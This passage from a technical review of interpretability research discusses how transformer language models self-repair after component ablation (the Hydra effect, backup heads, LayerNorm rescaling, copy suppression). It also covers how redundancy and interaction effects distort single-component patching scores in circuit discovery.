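In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far that logit fell.

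For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers that need it.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues compared every later layer's direct contribution before and after the ablation. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. Many late MLP layers, which normally push the top answer down, also did so less once the attention layer promoting it was ablated.

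In the middle layers, where the two effects were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response, and almost all of that response came from the MLP layers. Most of the repair at that depth therefore came from components lowering the answer's logit less than before, with little sign that others had taken over the ablated layer's role.

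The experiment shows that self-repair does not require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2. The experiment also used one kind of prompt and removed whole layers, which are large components.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads instead, on up to a million tokens of The Pile, a large collection of ordinary text and code. They defined

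self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, across several model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, and it varied greatly from token to token. For the same head, the rest of the model sometimes didn't compensate at all and sometimes compensated for more than the head had contributed, so that ablating the head improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M, L20H14, often had a large direct effect that had no clear relation to the effect of ablating it. Because of this variation, multiplying every ablation score by the same factor can't correct for self-repair.

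Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about how this affects finding circuits. A researcher only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and a few components matter far more than the rest. Halving the score of one of those few will often leave it above the cut-off. They expect errors mainly among borderline components, but warn that repair can be complete on narrow sets of prompts, which most circuit studies use.

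### How the repair happens

Some self-repair needs no other component to respond. Before computing the logits, the model applies LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a scale factor S proportional to the stream's length. A useful head often writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream and so makes it longer. Ablating the head shortens the stream, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains. If no later component responds,

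change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

where S′ is the scale factor after the ablation. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale has offset more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda studied one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. LayerNorm's scale factor fell on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with one from other text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero. On average across many layers, LayerNorm offset around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat that figure as a rough indication. The offset should be smaller for the logit differences used in circuit studies. In the indirect object task, a 2% change in scale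 adds only 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.56.

Other repair comes from MLP neurons that normally erase part of what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, their combined effect is 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A few neurons can account for much of it. In a Llama-7B layer with 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most for one head offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons do the repair on different prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens, so a ranking averaged over many prompts could easily leave such neurons out.

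Erasure of this kind also seems common without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, most layers in the first two-thirds of the network partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. When they scaled down the earlier layer's output, the next layer opposed it less. This makes it more plausible that anti-erasure is a by-product of normal processing. But the pattern cannot explain the indirect object results, because those came from GPT-2, one of the two families without it.

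Attention heads can also oppose an answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what the negative name movers in GPT-2 small do. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict that "love" will come again. Head L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for web text.

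On the indirect object task, the name movers predict "Mary", so L10H7 and the other negative head, L11H10, attend to "Mary" and suppress it. Without the name movers, the prediction is weaker and the negative heads suppress it less. This reduced suppression accounted for 39% of the repair by later heads.

By contrast, the name movers' output makes the backup name movers attend less to the name, so when that output is removed, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it themselves. To test whether they respond to the prediction of "Mary" itself, McDougall and colleagues removed only the direction for that prediction from what the later heads read from the name movers. Most backup heads barely changed, so they must respond to some other part of the name movers' output.

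*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found a similar split in Pythia-410M. Removing ten retrieval heads (which fetch information from earlier in the text) one at a time increased the backup response at each step, while copy suppression faded almost to nothing. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not activate the backup heads, but the same cut did change the copy-suppressing heads.

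*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that researchers found all these compensating components in the same way, by ablating part of the model and ranking the remaining components by how much they changed. It adds that measuring this response becomes less reliable further from the output, which is why every known compensator is in a late layer. The list of known compensators is therefore subject to a selection effect too, and may miss ones in earlier layers.

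### Why a score from the intact model can miss a backup

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that some backups are invisible to the usual scores. Their proof constructs a model with a backup head b and an irrelevant head n. Let q be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are removed, and let a_b and a_n be the activations of the two other heads, both equal to 1. The model's logits are

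z = base + [q + (1 − q) × a_b] × w

where w is a set of logit changes that favours some answer. The activation a_n does not appear, because n does nothing.

While the primary heads are present, q = 1 and the bracket equals 1 whatever a_b is. Ablating b therefore changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to a_b is (1 − q)w = 0. The same is true of n. The two heads have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects, so any score calculated from those three measurements must rank them equally. Once the primary heads are gone, q = 0 and the bracket becomes a_b, so b supplies all of w while n still does nothing.

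The proof shows that such a model is possible, but it doesn't show that real backups are perfectly silent. It also covers only those three measurements. A researcher who knows what to look for may still recognise a backup from other evidence in the intact model, such as which tokens a head attends to.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues propose finding backups by comparing each head's ablation effect before and after removing a known set of primary heads, S. They call the method conditional co-ablation, or CoAx. If z₀ is the intact model's logits, and a subscript names whatever has been ablated, the score of head u is

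score(u) = E(z_S − z_{S and u}) − E(z₀ − z_u)

E measures the size of a set of logit changes as their variance across the vocabulary, averaged over prompts. The variance weights each token by the probability the intact model gives it, so changes to likely tokens affect E most. Adding the same amount to every logit does not affect E.

A simpler measure of size is the square of the output change. With this measure, in the model with P and B, B scores 1 − 0 = 1 and an irrelevant head scores 0 − 0 = 0. A head that matters equally in both states also scores zero, because the subtraction removes any importance it already had. The remaining score reflects the head's interaction effects with the removed set.

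Gong and colleagues tested the method on the indirect object circuit. Zeroing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%. (They used different prompts and a different ablation from Wang and colleagues, so the figures are not directly comparable.) The direct contributions to the logit difference changed much more:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
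| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

By Gong and colleagues' figures, the eight backups account for only about half of the recovery, though the paper credits it to them. The backups gained 1.11, and the other heads, which include the two negative name movers, gained 1.16. The negative name movers had less to suppress.

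Removing the name movers and backups together lowered the logit difference by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the effects of removing each of the eleven heads alone (0.67). About half of the logit difference remained, so the real circuit is less fragile than the two-part example.

The main test was whether CoAx could pick the eight backups out of the 141 heads that are not name movers. Gong and colleagues report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the rest, and is 0.5 for a random ranking.

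| Ranking | Uses the known name movers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | No | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching in the intact model | No | 0.650 |
| Attribution patching with GradDrop in the intact model | No | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | Yes | 0.758 |
| Attribution patching after removing the name movers | Yes | 0.767 |
| Change in the GradDrop score after removing the name movers | Yes | 0.938 |
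| CoAx | Yes | 0.941 |

The gap between 0.941 and 0.665 slightly overstates CoAx's advantage, because only CoAx was given the identities of the name-mover heads. Rankings that used the same information but only the damaged model reached about 0.76, so most of the remaining gain comes from comparing the two states. The GradDrop comparison does almost as well, which suggests the comparison matters more than the particular score.

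Two rankings from the intact model also did well. Ranking heads by how closely their activity followed that of the name movers gave 0.93, and ranking them by their attention to the right name gave 0.96. These results don't contradict the proof, because both rankings use information that the proof excludes. The first requires knowing which heads are the name movers, and the second requires knowing what the backups do.

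A ranking with a high AUC can still leave many backup heads off a short list. The top eight heads by CoAx included four of the eight backups, and the top 20 included about six. Ranking by ablation effect in the intact model put none of the backups in the top 20.

Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the same three heads, which could make the test circular. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without removing any heads. It contains the five heads that attend to and copy the right name, as name movers do, but contribute little in the intact model. Three of them were also on the original list. CoAx scored 0.983 on the new list, while ablation in the intact model scored 0.444.

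### Testing whether the backups do the repair

Any large disturbance might make some heads matter more. To test whether this explained the result, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change in the logits. With these matched sets as S, the average AUC was about 0.40, compared with about 0.94 for the real name movers on the same prompts. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing.

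They also checked the effect of LayerNorm by fixing its scale factors at their values from the intact model. The backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, and the AUC rose to 0.983. Rescaling had added noise to the ranking but was not the reason the backups stood out.

To test whether the selected heads perform the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze eight other heads at their outputs from the intact model, so they could not respond. Any further fall in the logit difference measures the repair that those eight heads would have supplied.

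| Frozen heads | Further fall in logit difference | Documented backups among them |
|---|---|---|
| The documented backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| Top eight by CoAx | 0.90 | 4 |
| Top eight by GradDrop in the intact model | 1.36 | 0 |
| Top eight by similarity to the name movers' activity | 1.97 | 3 |
| Eight random heads | 0.27 | 0.25 on average |

The heads chosen by CoAx do contribute to the repair. But the GradDrop list caused a larger fall even though it contained none of the documented backups, so the size of the fall cannot show that a method found the right heads. One possible reason for the larger fall is that freezing a negative head also blocks repair, because the head keeps opposing the answer at full strength.

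Gong and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add two tests. The first measured how far a circuit's response to losing the name movers differs from the full model's. Adding the CoAx heads to a circuit without backups reduced this gap from 0.47 to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit. However, the gap fell to 0.18 when they instead added the eight heads whose ablation had the largest effect once the name movers were gone. Only one of those eight is a documented backup.

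In the second test, they removed the name movers along with eight chosen heads and compared the result with removing the documented backups. The logit differences were 0.99 apart on average for the CoAx heads and 1.24 apart for random heads, a modest improvement.

### Weaker evidence from other tasks and models

No other task has a comparable list of known backups. Gong and colleagues instead froze one head at a time and used the resulting loss to measure how much repair that head supplied. They tested four kinds of primary head in GPT-2 small (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate token heads), with three sets of prompts for each.

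The rank correlation between the CoAx score and this measure was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123. It was about 0.20 for name movers and induction heads, and only 0.03 for duplicate token heads. A correlation this low is of little use for deciding which individual heads to examine.

They also tested eight other models, of up to 8 billion parameters, on text that repeats a random sequence. They removed the four main induction heads along with ten more chosen by CoAx. In all eight models, this damaged the prediction of repeated tokens more than choosing the ten at random instead. But choosing them by GradDrop scores from the intact models worked just as well on average, with 6.9 times the damage of random heads, compared with 6.7 times for CoAx. So CoAx's large advantage on the indirect object task has not yet carried over to finding important heads elsewhere. CoAx also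 needs someone to identify the primary heads first, so it cannot help if the original filter missed those too.

### Whether a silent backup belongs in the explanation

One can argue that a backup that does nothing on ordinary prompts has no place in an explanation of how the model answers them. In the two-part example, P produced the answer and B wrote nothing, so on this view a filter should drop B. Ablation also puts the model into internal states that perhaps no real input would produce, and Rushing and Nanda suggest that some self-repair may be an uninteresting result of this.

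This position is reasonable if the explanation covers only what happens on a fixed set of prompts and the backup heads contribute nothing while the model is intact. In the intact GPT-2 small, however, the backup heads together contributed 0.57 to a logit difference of 2.57.

Rushing and Nanda found that backup name movers also sometimes move names in ordinary text. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names too. This fits what they call the iterative inference hypothesis, in which heads in several layers can do the same task, and the first to do it leaves a signal that the task is complete. A "backup" would then be an ordinary name mover that, on these prompts, comes after another head has already moved the name. The hypothesis doesn't cover every kind of head, since induction and previous token heads do not seem to be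 repaired this way.

Backups matter most when someone uses the explanation to change the model. A developer who deleted the three name movers to stop GPT-2 small from completing these sentences would leave 89% of the logit difference in place. Gong and colleagues warn that self-repair can lead people to claim falsely that they have removed a behaviour. Testing the edited model would reveal this failure, but self-repair varies so much between prompts that a behaviour could disappear on the test prompts and survive on others.

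Leaving out silent backups also does not correct the primary's score. In the two-part example, P alone produces the effect in normal use, but single ablations and plain gradients both score it zero because B would replace it. Someone who wants to explain only the intact model still has to account for B, or the filter will discard P as well.

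## Redundant causes and interaction effects

Patching one component at a time can mislead even when no other component changes its behaviour to compensate. Two components may do the same job at the same time, or they may work only together. The effect of patching one then depends on the state of the other, so even exact scores for individual components can rank them wrongly.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

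Heimersheim and Nanda's AND and OR gates describe two ways for a component to combine its inputs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add the ADDER gate, whose output is the sum of its inputs. They build all three in a toy transformer with two attention heads. Suppose each head writes 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and let x be the total. The gates are

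AND: y = max(0, x − 1)

OR: y = min(1, x)

ADDER: y = x

The table gives the effect on the output of patching one head or both.

| Gate | Noising one | Noising both | Denoising one | Denoising both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The two single effects add up to the joint effect only for the ADDER gate. Noising misses the OR heads, as Heimersheim and Nanda warned, and it also overstates the AND heads. Each AND head scores 1, so the pair totals 2, but the gate's whole output is only 1. The AND heads therefore tie with the ADDER heads, even though the ADDER pair contributes twice as much. Denoising misses the AND heads and overstates the OR heads.

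### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers call what happens at an OR gate overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows their standard example, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds that neither rock broke it. Activation patching can miss redundant causes in the same way, because it also tests one component at a time.

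If Suzy's rock arrives first, the bottle is already broken when Billy's gets there. Philosophers call this preemption, and Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as examples of it. He argues that single ablations would find the first cause and miss the second. But if the backup compensates perfectly, as in the two-part example of P and B, single ablations miss both causes.

Preemption is usually easier to uncover than overdetermination, because a researcher can ablate the known heads and look for backups. With overdetermination there may be no known head to start from, so Mueller thinks researchers may have to search over sets of components.

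Redundancy can also come from a narrow choice of prompts. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a component that predicts country names. On some prompts the two neurons would have nearly the same effect, and either could replace the other. A wider range of prompts would show that their effects differ.

Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push the same way, their effects usually add, so each one has a measurable effect. He still objected to treating the missed causes as a small, acceptable loss. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, filtering components by attribution will miss those kinds more often.

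Patching can also miss the early steps of a mechanism when it scores components by their effect on the final output. Marks and colleagues found a circuit in Pythia-70M for continuing numbered lists. It included a latent that promotes the next item, but nothing that showed how the model computes that latent. Mueller repeated the search, scoring components by their effect on that latent's activation instead. He found earlier latents that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences.

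### Searching in both directions

How much of an OR gate a researcher finds depends on the search method. Chen and colleagues compare three kinds, all of which normally use noising and score the connections between components:

- **Gradient ranking** scores each connection while all the others are intact. It misses both inputs to an OR gate.
- **Greedy search** tests connections in turn and leaves out any that seem unimportant. It drops the first OR input without consequence, then finds that the second has become essential. The order of the search decides which one survives.
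- **Learned masks** adjust an on-off switch for every connection at once. They keep one OR input, because the second makes the circuit larger without making it more accurate.

All three behaved this way in the toy transformer. Chen and colleagues also show that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every AND and ADDER input but only one input from each OR gate. Minimizing a circuit therefore removes redundant parts without lowering the faithfulness score.

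The proposed remedy is to measure both the noising and the denoising effect of each connection and combine the two. Comparing the lists of connections that each method finds also shows which type of gate they feed into: those found only by noising are AND inputs, those found only by denoising are OR inputs, and those found by both are ADDER inputs. The lists have to be about the same length, or ADDER inputs missing from the shorter list will be mislabeled.

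Chen and colleagues tested the combined method on three tasks in GPT-2 small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. They removed each circuit from the model and measured the damage, a simpler test of completeness than Wang and colleagues' comparison over many subsets. Removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising-only circuit of the same size, and the difference was largest for gradient ranking.

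The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues repeated each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For indirect object circuits of 1,000 connections, switching from noising alone to the combined method reduced the average disagreement by 90 connections for learned masks, 22 for greedy search and 5 for gradient ranking.

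Faithfulness hardly improved overall, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better. Their theory predicts this result, since a circuit with one input from each OR gate is already faithful. With gradient ranking, however, the combined circuits were clearly more faithful, as one would expect if noising alone had missed both inputs to an OR gate. The method therefore helps most with gradient ranking, which top-k filters commonly use.

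The gates recovered from the indirect object task also made sense. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates joined heads with different roles, such as a duplicate token head and a previous token head feeding an induction head. But each connection gets an all-or-nothing label based on which of two cut-offs it passes.

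### The interaction inside a noising score

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure the same problem on a continuous scale. They split the noising effect of a component into two parts:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

interaction = Y(clean) − Y(clean, with the component at its corrupted value) − Y(corrupted, with the component at its clean value) + Y(corrupted)

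As before, Y is the logit difference. The denoising effect is the component's contribution when the rest of the model is corrupted. The interaction is how much that contribution changes when the rest of the model is clean instead. For a head feeding the OR gate, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which cancels the denoising effect of 1. For an AND head it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for an ADDER head it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.

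They measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of indirect object prompts. In each pair, the corrupted prompt used the same sentence with three new names, all different. The table shows some of the heads, with their ranks in brackets.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
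| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.100 | −0.024 (128) |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5) |

L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of any head. Its clean output alone raises the logit difference of a corrupted run by 2.575. In the clean run, the interaction removes most of this, leaving a noising effect of 2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294. A researcher who kept only the ten heads with the highest noising scores would leave out the strongest name mover in the model.

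The four backup heads that behave like name movers also rank lower by noising (between 15th and 128th) than by denoising (between 4th and 12th).

Ranking by denoising instead misses a different part of the circuit. All nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads rank in the top 26 by noising, but only L5H5 does by denoising. These heads help the model detect a repeated name, and the corrupted prompts contain no repeated name. Restoring the clean output of one such head has little effect while the heads it works with are still corrupted.

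The paper ranks heads from most helpful to most harmful, which exaggerates some of the drops in rank. L9H6 is 142nd in that order, but its noising effect is the ninth largest when the sign is ignored, as it is in many filters. Three of the four backups would also be included with a cut-off at 26 heads, the size of the published circuit. L9H9 and the backups could be left out mainly when the list is short.

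### Why similar prompts reduce the problem

The agreement between the two rankings depends heavily on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report these rank correlations across the heads of GPT-2 small:

| Task | Correlation between noising and denoising |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.996 |
| Indirect objects, with the names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Later year ("The war lasted from…") | 0.513 |
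| Indirect objects, with three new names | 0.509 |

The correlation fell to 0.15 for indirect objects with new names in GPT-2 medium, and to 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL.

For a smooth model, the interaction can be written as

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the component, such as the rest of the residual stream at that point. The matrix H̄ is the average of the second derivatives of the later computation. The interaction disappears if either change is zero, or if the later computation adds their effects.

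For example, suppose the output is the product of a component m and its bypass b. If both fall from 1 on the clean prompt to 0 on the corrupted one, the noising effect is 1, the denoising effect is 0 and the interaction is 1. If both fall only to 0.9, the noising effect is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, the denoising effect is 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09 and the interaction is 0.01. Making the changes ten times smaller makes the interaction a hundred times smaller, and reduces it from 100% to 10% of the corresponding noising effect.

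But patching between similar prompts can miss components altogether. With the names swapped, both prompts still contain a repeated name, so patching reveals less about how the model detects repeats. Noising then ranks all four induction heads outside the top 26, including L5H5, which ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three new names. The two rankings agree closely, but both omit the same heads.

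Some standard benchmarks also make the problem look smaller than it is. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from short programs, because the right circuit is known in advance. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a negligible interaction for every component and pair of prompts. Good results on these models are therefore weak evidence of how well a method handles interactions in a trained model.

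### Joint effects of groups

When a researcher patches several components together, their individual interactions with the rest of the model are only part of the difficulty. The components also interact with one another:

joint noising effect = sum of the single noising effects + cross-interaction

This is 1 = 0 + 0 + 1 for the OR gate and 1 = 1 + 1 − 1 for the AND gate. The cross-interaction has the opposite sign to the interaction in each head's own score, which makes the two easy to confuse.

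Because of interactions between a circuit's heads and the other heads, ablating more heads can have a smaller effect. In GPT-2 small, ablating the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone. This happened on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

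The 118 heads outside the circuit help the model while the circuit is working. When the circuit is removed, they push the output towards the wrong name, and removing them too recovers about 1.1 of the loss. A single score cannot describe these heads, because whether they help or harm depends on the state of the circuit.

The sign of a cross-interaction can indicate how two heads are related. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine heads that detect repeats. All 36 pairs had a negative cross-interaction, as one would expect from an AND gate, because the S-inhibition heads use the signals that the repeat-detecting heads supply.

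A positive sign is harder to interpret, because heads that are not redundant can also produce one. The S-inhibition heads have positive cross-interactions with the negative name movers, although the two groups do opposite jobs. Without the S-inhibition head L8H6, the negative head L10H7 does about half as much harm, 0.62 instead of 1.25. Removing both heads therefore hurts the model more than the sum of their separate scores, as with an OR gate.

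Papers also disagree about how to interpret a joint effect that is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) ablated attention heads and MLP neurons in medical language models, separately and together. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the joint effect was 24% smaller than the sum, which the paper interprets as redundancy. In the gate scheme, this pattern indicates an AND gate, where the first ablation has already broken what the second would break. Ablating redundant components together, by contrast, does more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The 24% figure is a single measurement that nobody has replicated.

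A pair of heads need not have one fixed relationship. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) took ten heads from the indirect object circuit and tested all 1,024 combinations of active and ablated heads. The name mover L10H0 had a single-head score of −0.235. Adding it changed the logit difference by between −0.245 and 0.783, depending on which of the other nine heads were active.

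For each pair, Aghilar and colleagues also recorded the strongest redundancy and the strongest synergy (a joint gain above the sum) in any combination. Pairs of name movers averaged 0.165 for redundancy and 0.272 for synergy, so the same two heads could be redundant in one combination and synergistic in another. By these figures, name movers showed more synergy than redundancy, as did S-inhibition heads, although the paper describes pairs with the same role as mainly redundant.

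Even testing every pair can miss an interaction. Aghilar and colleagues give the example of three binary inputs whose output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The three inputs together determine the output, but if they are random, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 even when any two of them are known. No single input or pair therefore has any effect on the average output.

### Backup heads that do not respond

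Cross-interactions also provide a direct test of the backup heads. If a head takes over from the name movers, its noising effect should grow once they are gone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' figures imply the following effects for the eight heads that Wang and colleagues labelled as backups:

| Head | Main behaviour | Name movers present | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | Copies the right name | 0.113 | 0.098 |
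| L10H1 | Copies the right name | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| L9H0 | Copies the right name | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| L10H6 | Copies the right name | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| L10H2 | Copies both names | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| L11H9 | Copies both names | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| L9H7 | Follows the subject | 0.336 | 0.364 |
| L11H2 | Follows the subject | −0.359 | 0.237 |

The first three heads copy the right name, as a backup name mover should, but they matter about as much with the name movers as without them. The largest changes are in L11H2, which switches from harmful to helpful, and L10H2, but neither head behaves much like a name mover.

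The model's structure makes the result for L9H0 less surprising. L9H0 is in the same layer as L9H6 and L9H9, and one layer before L10H0, so it cannot receive output from these three name movers, and ablating them cannot change its own output.

Wang and colleagues' rule for choosing the backups did not require a head's effect to grow after the knockout. At least three of the eight backups look more like minor name movers that work alongside the main ones. Their negative interactions suggest that they overlap with something in the clean run, but apparently not with the three main name movers.

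Gong and colleagues found that the eight heads together contributed much more once the name movers were removed. The two results can both be right, because the studies used different methods. Gong and colleagues set the name movers to zero and added up the whole group's direct contributions, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the name movers' outputs with values from another prompt and measured each head's total effect. Whether a head counts as a backup seems to depend on how one ablates the primary heads and what one measures.

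### Gradient bloats and hidden heroes

Redundancy can also distort the ablation scores that researchers use to judge a gradient ranking. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers, each with 16 attention heads and four MLP layers, to reverse or sort lists of whole numbers. The training lists had three to seven numbers, and the test lists were longer.

Ye ranked the 20 components by the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to their weights, which measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in those weights. Attribution patching instead uses gradients with respect to activations. Ye then compared the weight-gradient ranking with the accuracy lost when he replaced each component's output with its average.

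The rank correlation between the gradient and ablation rankings was 0.72 for reversing and 0.27 for sorting, and in one sorting model it was −0.18. Ye calls a component a gradient bloat if it ranks at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation, and a hidden hero if it ranks at least six places lower. Over ten sorting models, the second layer had 21 of the 35 bloats among the attention heads, and the last layer had 17 of the 31 heroes.

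The importance of the hidden heroes is clearest in the reversing task, where ablating the top two reduced accuracy by 36.4 percentage points. Ablating the top two bloats reduced it by 10.1 points, yet a filter based on weight gradients would have ranked the bloats higher.

In the sorting task, the result was reversed. Ablating the top two bloats lowered performance by 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for the top two heroes. To explain this, Ye ablated the bloats one at a time and then together. The average loss was 3.1 points for one bloat and 43.8 points for all of them. He reports that joint ablation did 14 times as much damage as predicted from the individual results.

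That ratio, 43.8 / 3.1, compares the damage from a whole group with the average damage from one member. If the effects simply added, a group of four would already give a ratio of 4, so the joint damage should be compared with the sum of the single effects. Ye does not state how many components he ablated together, but 35 bloat heads across ten models averages 3.5 per model. Their single effects would add up to about 11 points, so the joint damage was probably closer to four times that sum.

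Most of the models still have redundancy. In one, ablating single bloats slightly improved accuracy on average, while ablating them together reduced it from 73% to zero. In another, ablating a single bloat reduced accuracy by 9 points on average, and ablating them together reduced it by only 14, less than twice the average single loss.

These results also undermine the name "bloat". Ye treats single ablations as the true measure of importance and concludes that the gradient overrates these components. But if the model fails without them, the gradient correctly ranked them highly as a group, and the single ablations underrated them. A disagreement between gradient and ablation rankings does not by itself show which is wrong.

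### How far larger models depart from additivity

The year task in GPT-2 small is a moderate example of redundancy. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the second MLP layer lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the third lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of 0.891. Each layer had a substantial effect on its own, so a ranking by single effects would understate their importance but would not necessarily drop either one.

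For attention heads, ignoring interactions can make little difference. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of selecting heads that affect gender bias. One ranks heads by their individual effects and takes the highest. The other is a greedy selection, which repeatedly adds the head with the largest effect given those already chosen. With 10% of the heads in GPT-2 small, the individual ranking achieved 93% and 97% of the greedy selection's joint effect on two datasets. With 40% of the heads in GPT-2 medium, the lower of the two figures was 86%.

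Yan and colleagues found much larger departures from additivity for pairs of MLP layers, but some of these may come from their measure, which is the relative change in a ratio of two probabilities. Suppose each of two layers triples the ratio when patched alone, and their effects on the logit difference add. Patching both then multiplies the ratio by nine. Each single effect is 3 − 1 = 2, but the joint effect is 9 − 1 = 8, twice the sum. The pair would appear to interact strongly in ratios even though it would be an ADDER gate in logits.

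A yes-or-no measure can create apparent redundancy in a similar way. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied how models answer questions about images when the image conflicts with what the model learned in training. Ablating a group of 21 heads in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-VL often changed the model's answer. In 85.5% of the examples where it did, ablating any single head in the group was not enough to change the answer. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

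Ablating a single one of the Qwen-VL heads reduced the logit margin of the answer that the group supported by between 0.2 and 1.7. Many of these heads made real contributions that were each too small to change the answer, so a researcher who counted only changed answers would conclude that most of the heads were interchangeable or irrelevant.

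## Behaviour spread over many small contributions

A filter can leave out most of a behaviour even when every score is exact and no two components interact. Suppose 305 components produce an effect of 100 units. Five of them contribute 8 units each, and the other 300 contribute 0.2 each.

| Components kept | Share of the effect |
|---|---|
| Top 5 | 40% |
| Top 20 | 43% |
| Top 105 | 60% |
| Top 255 | 90% |

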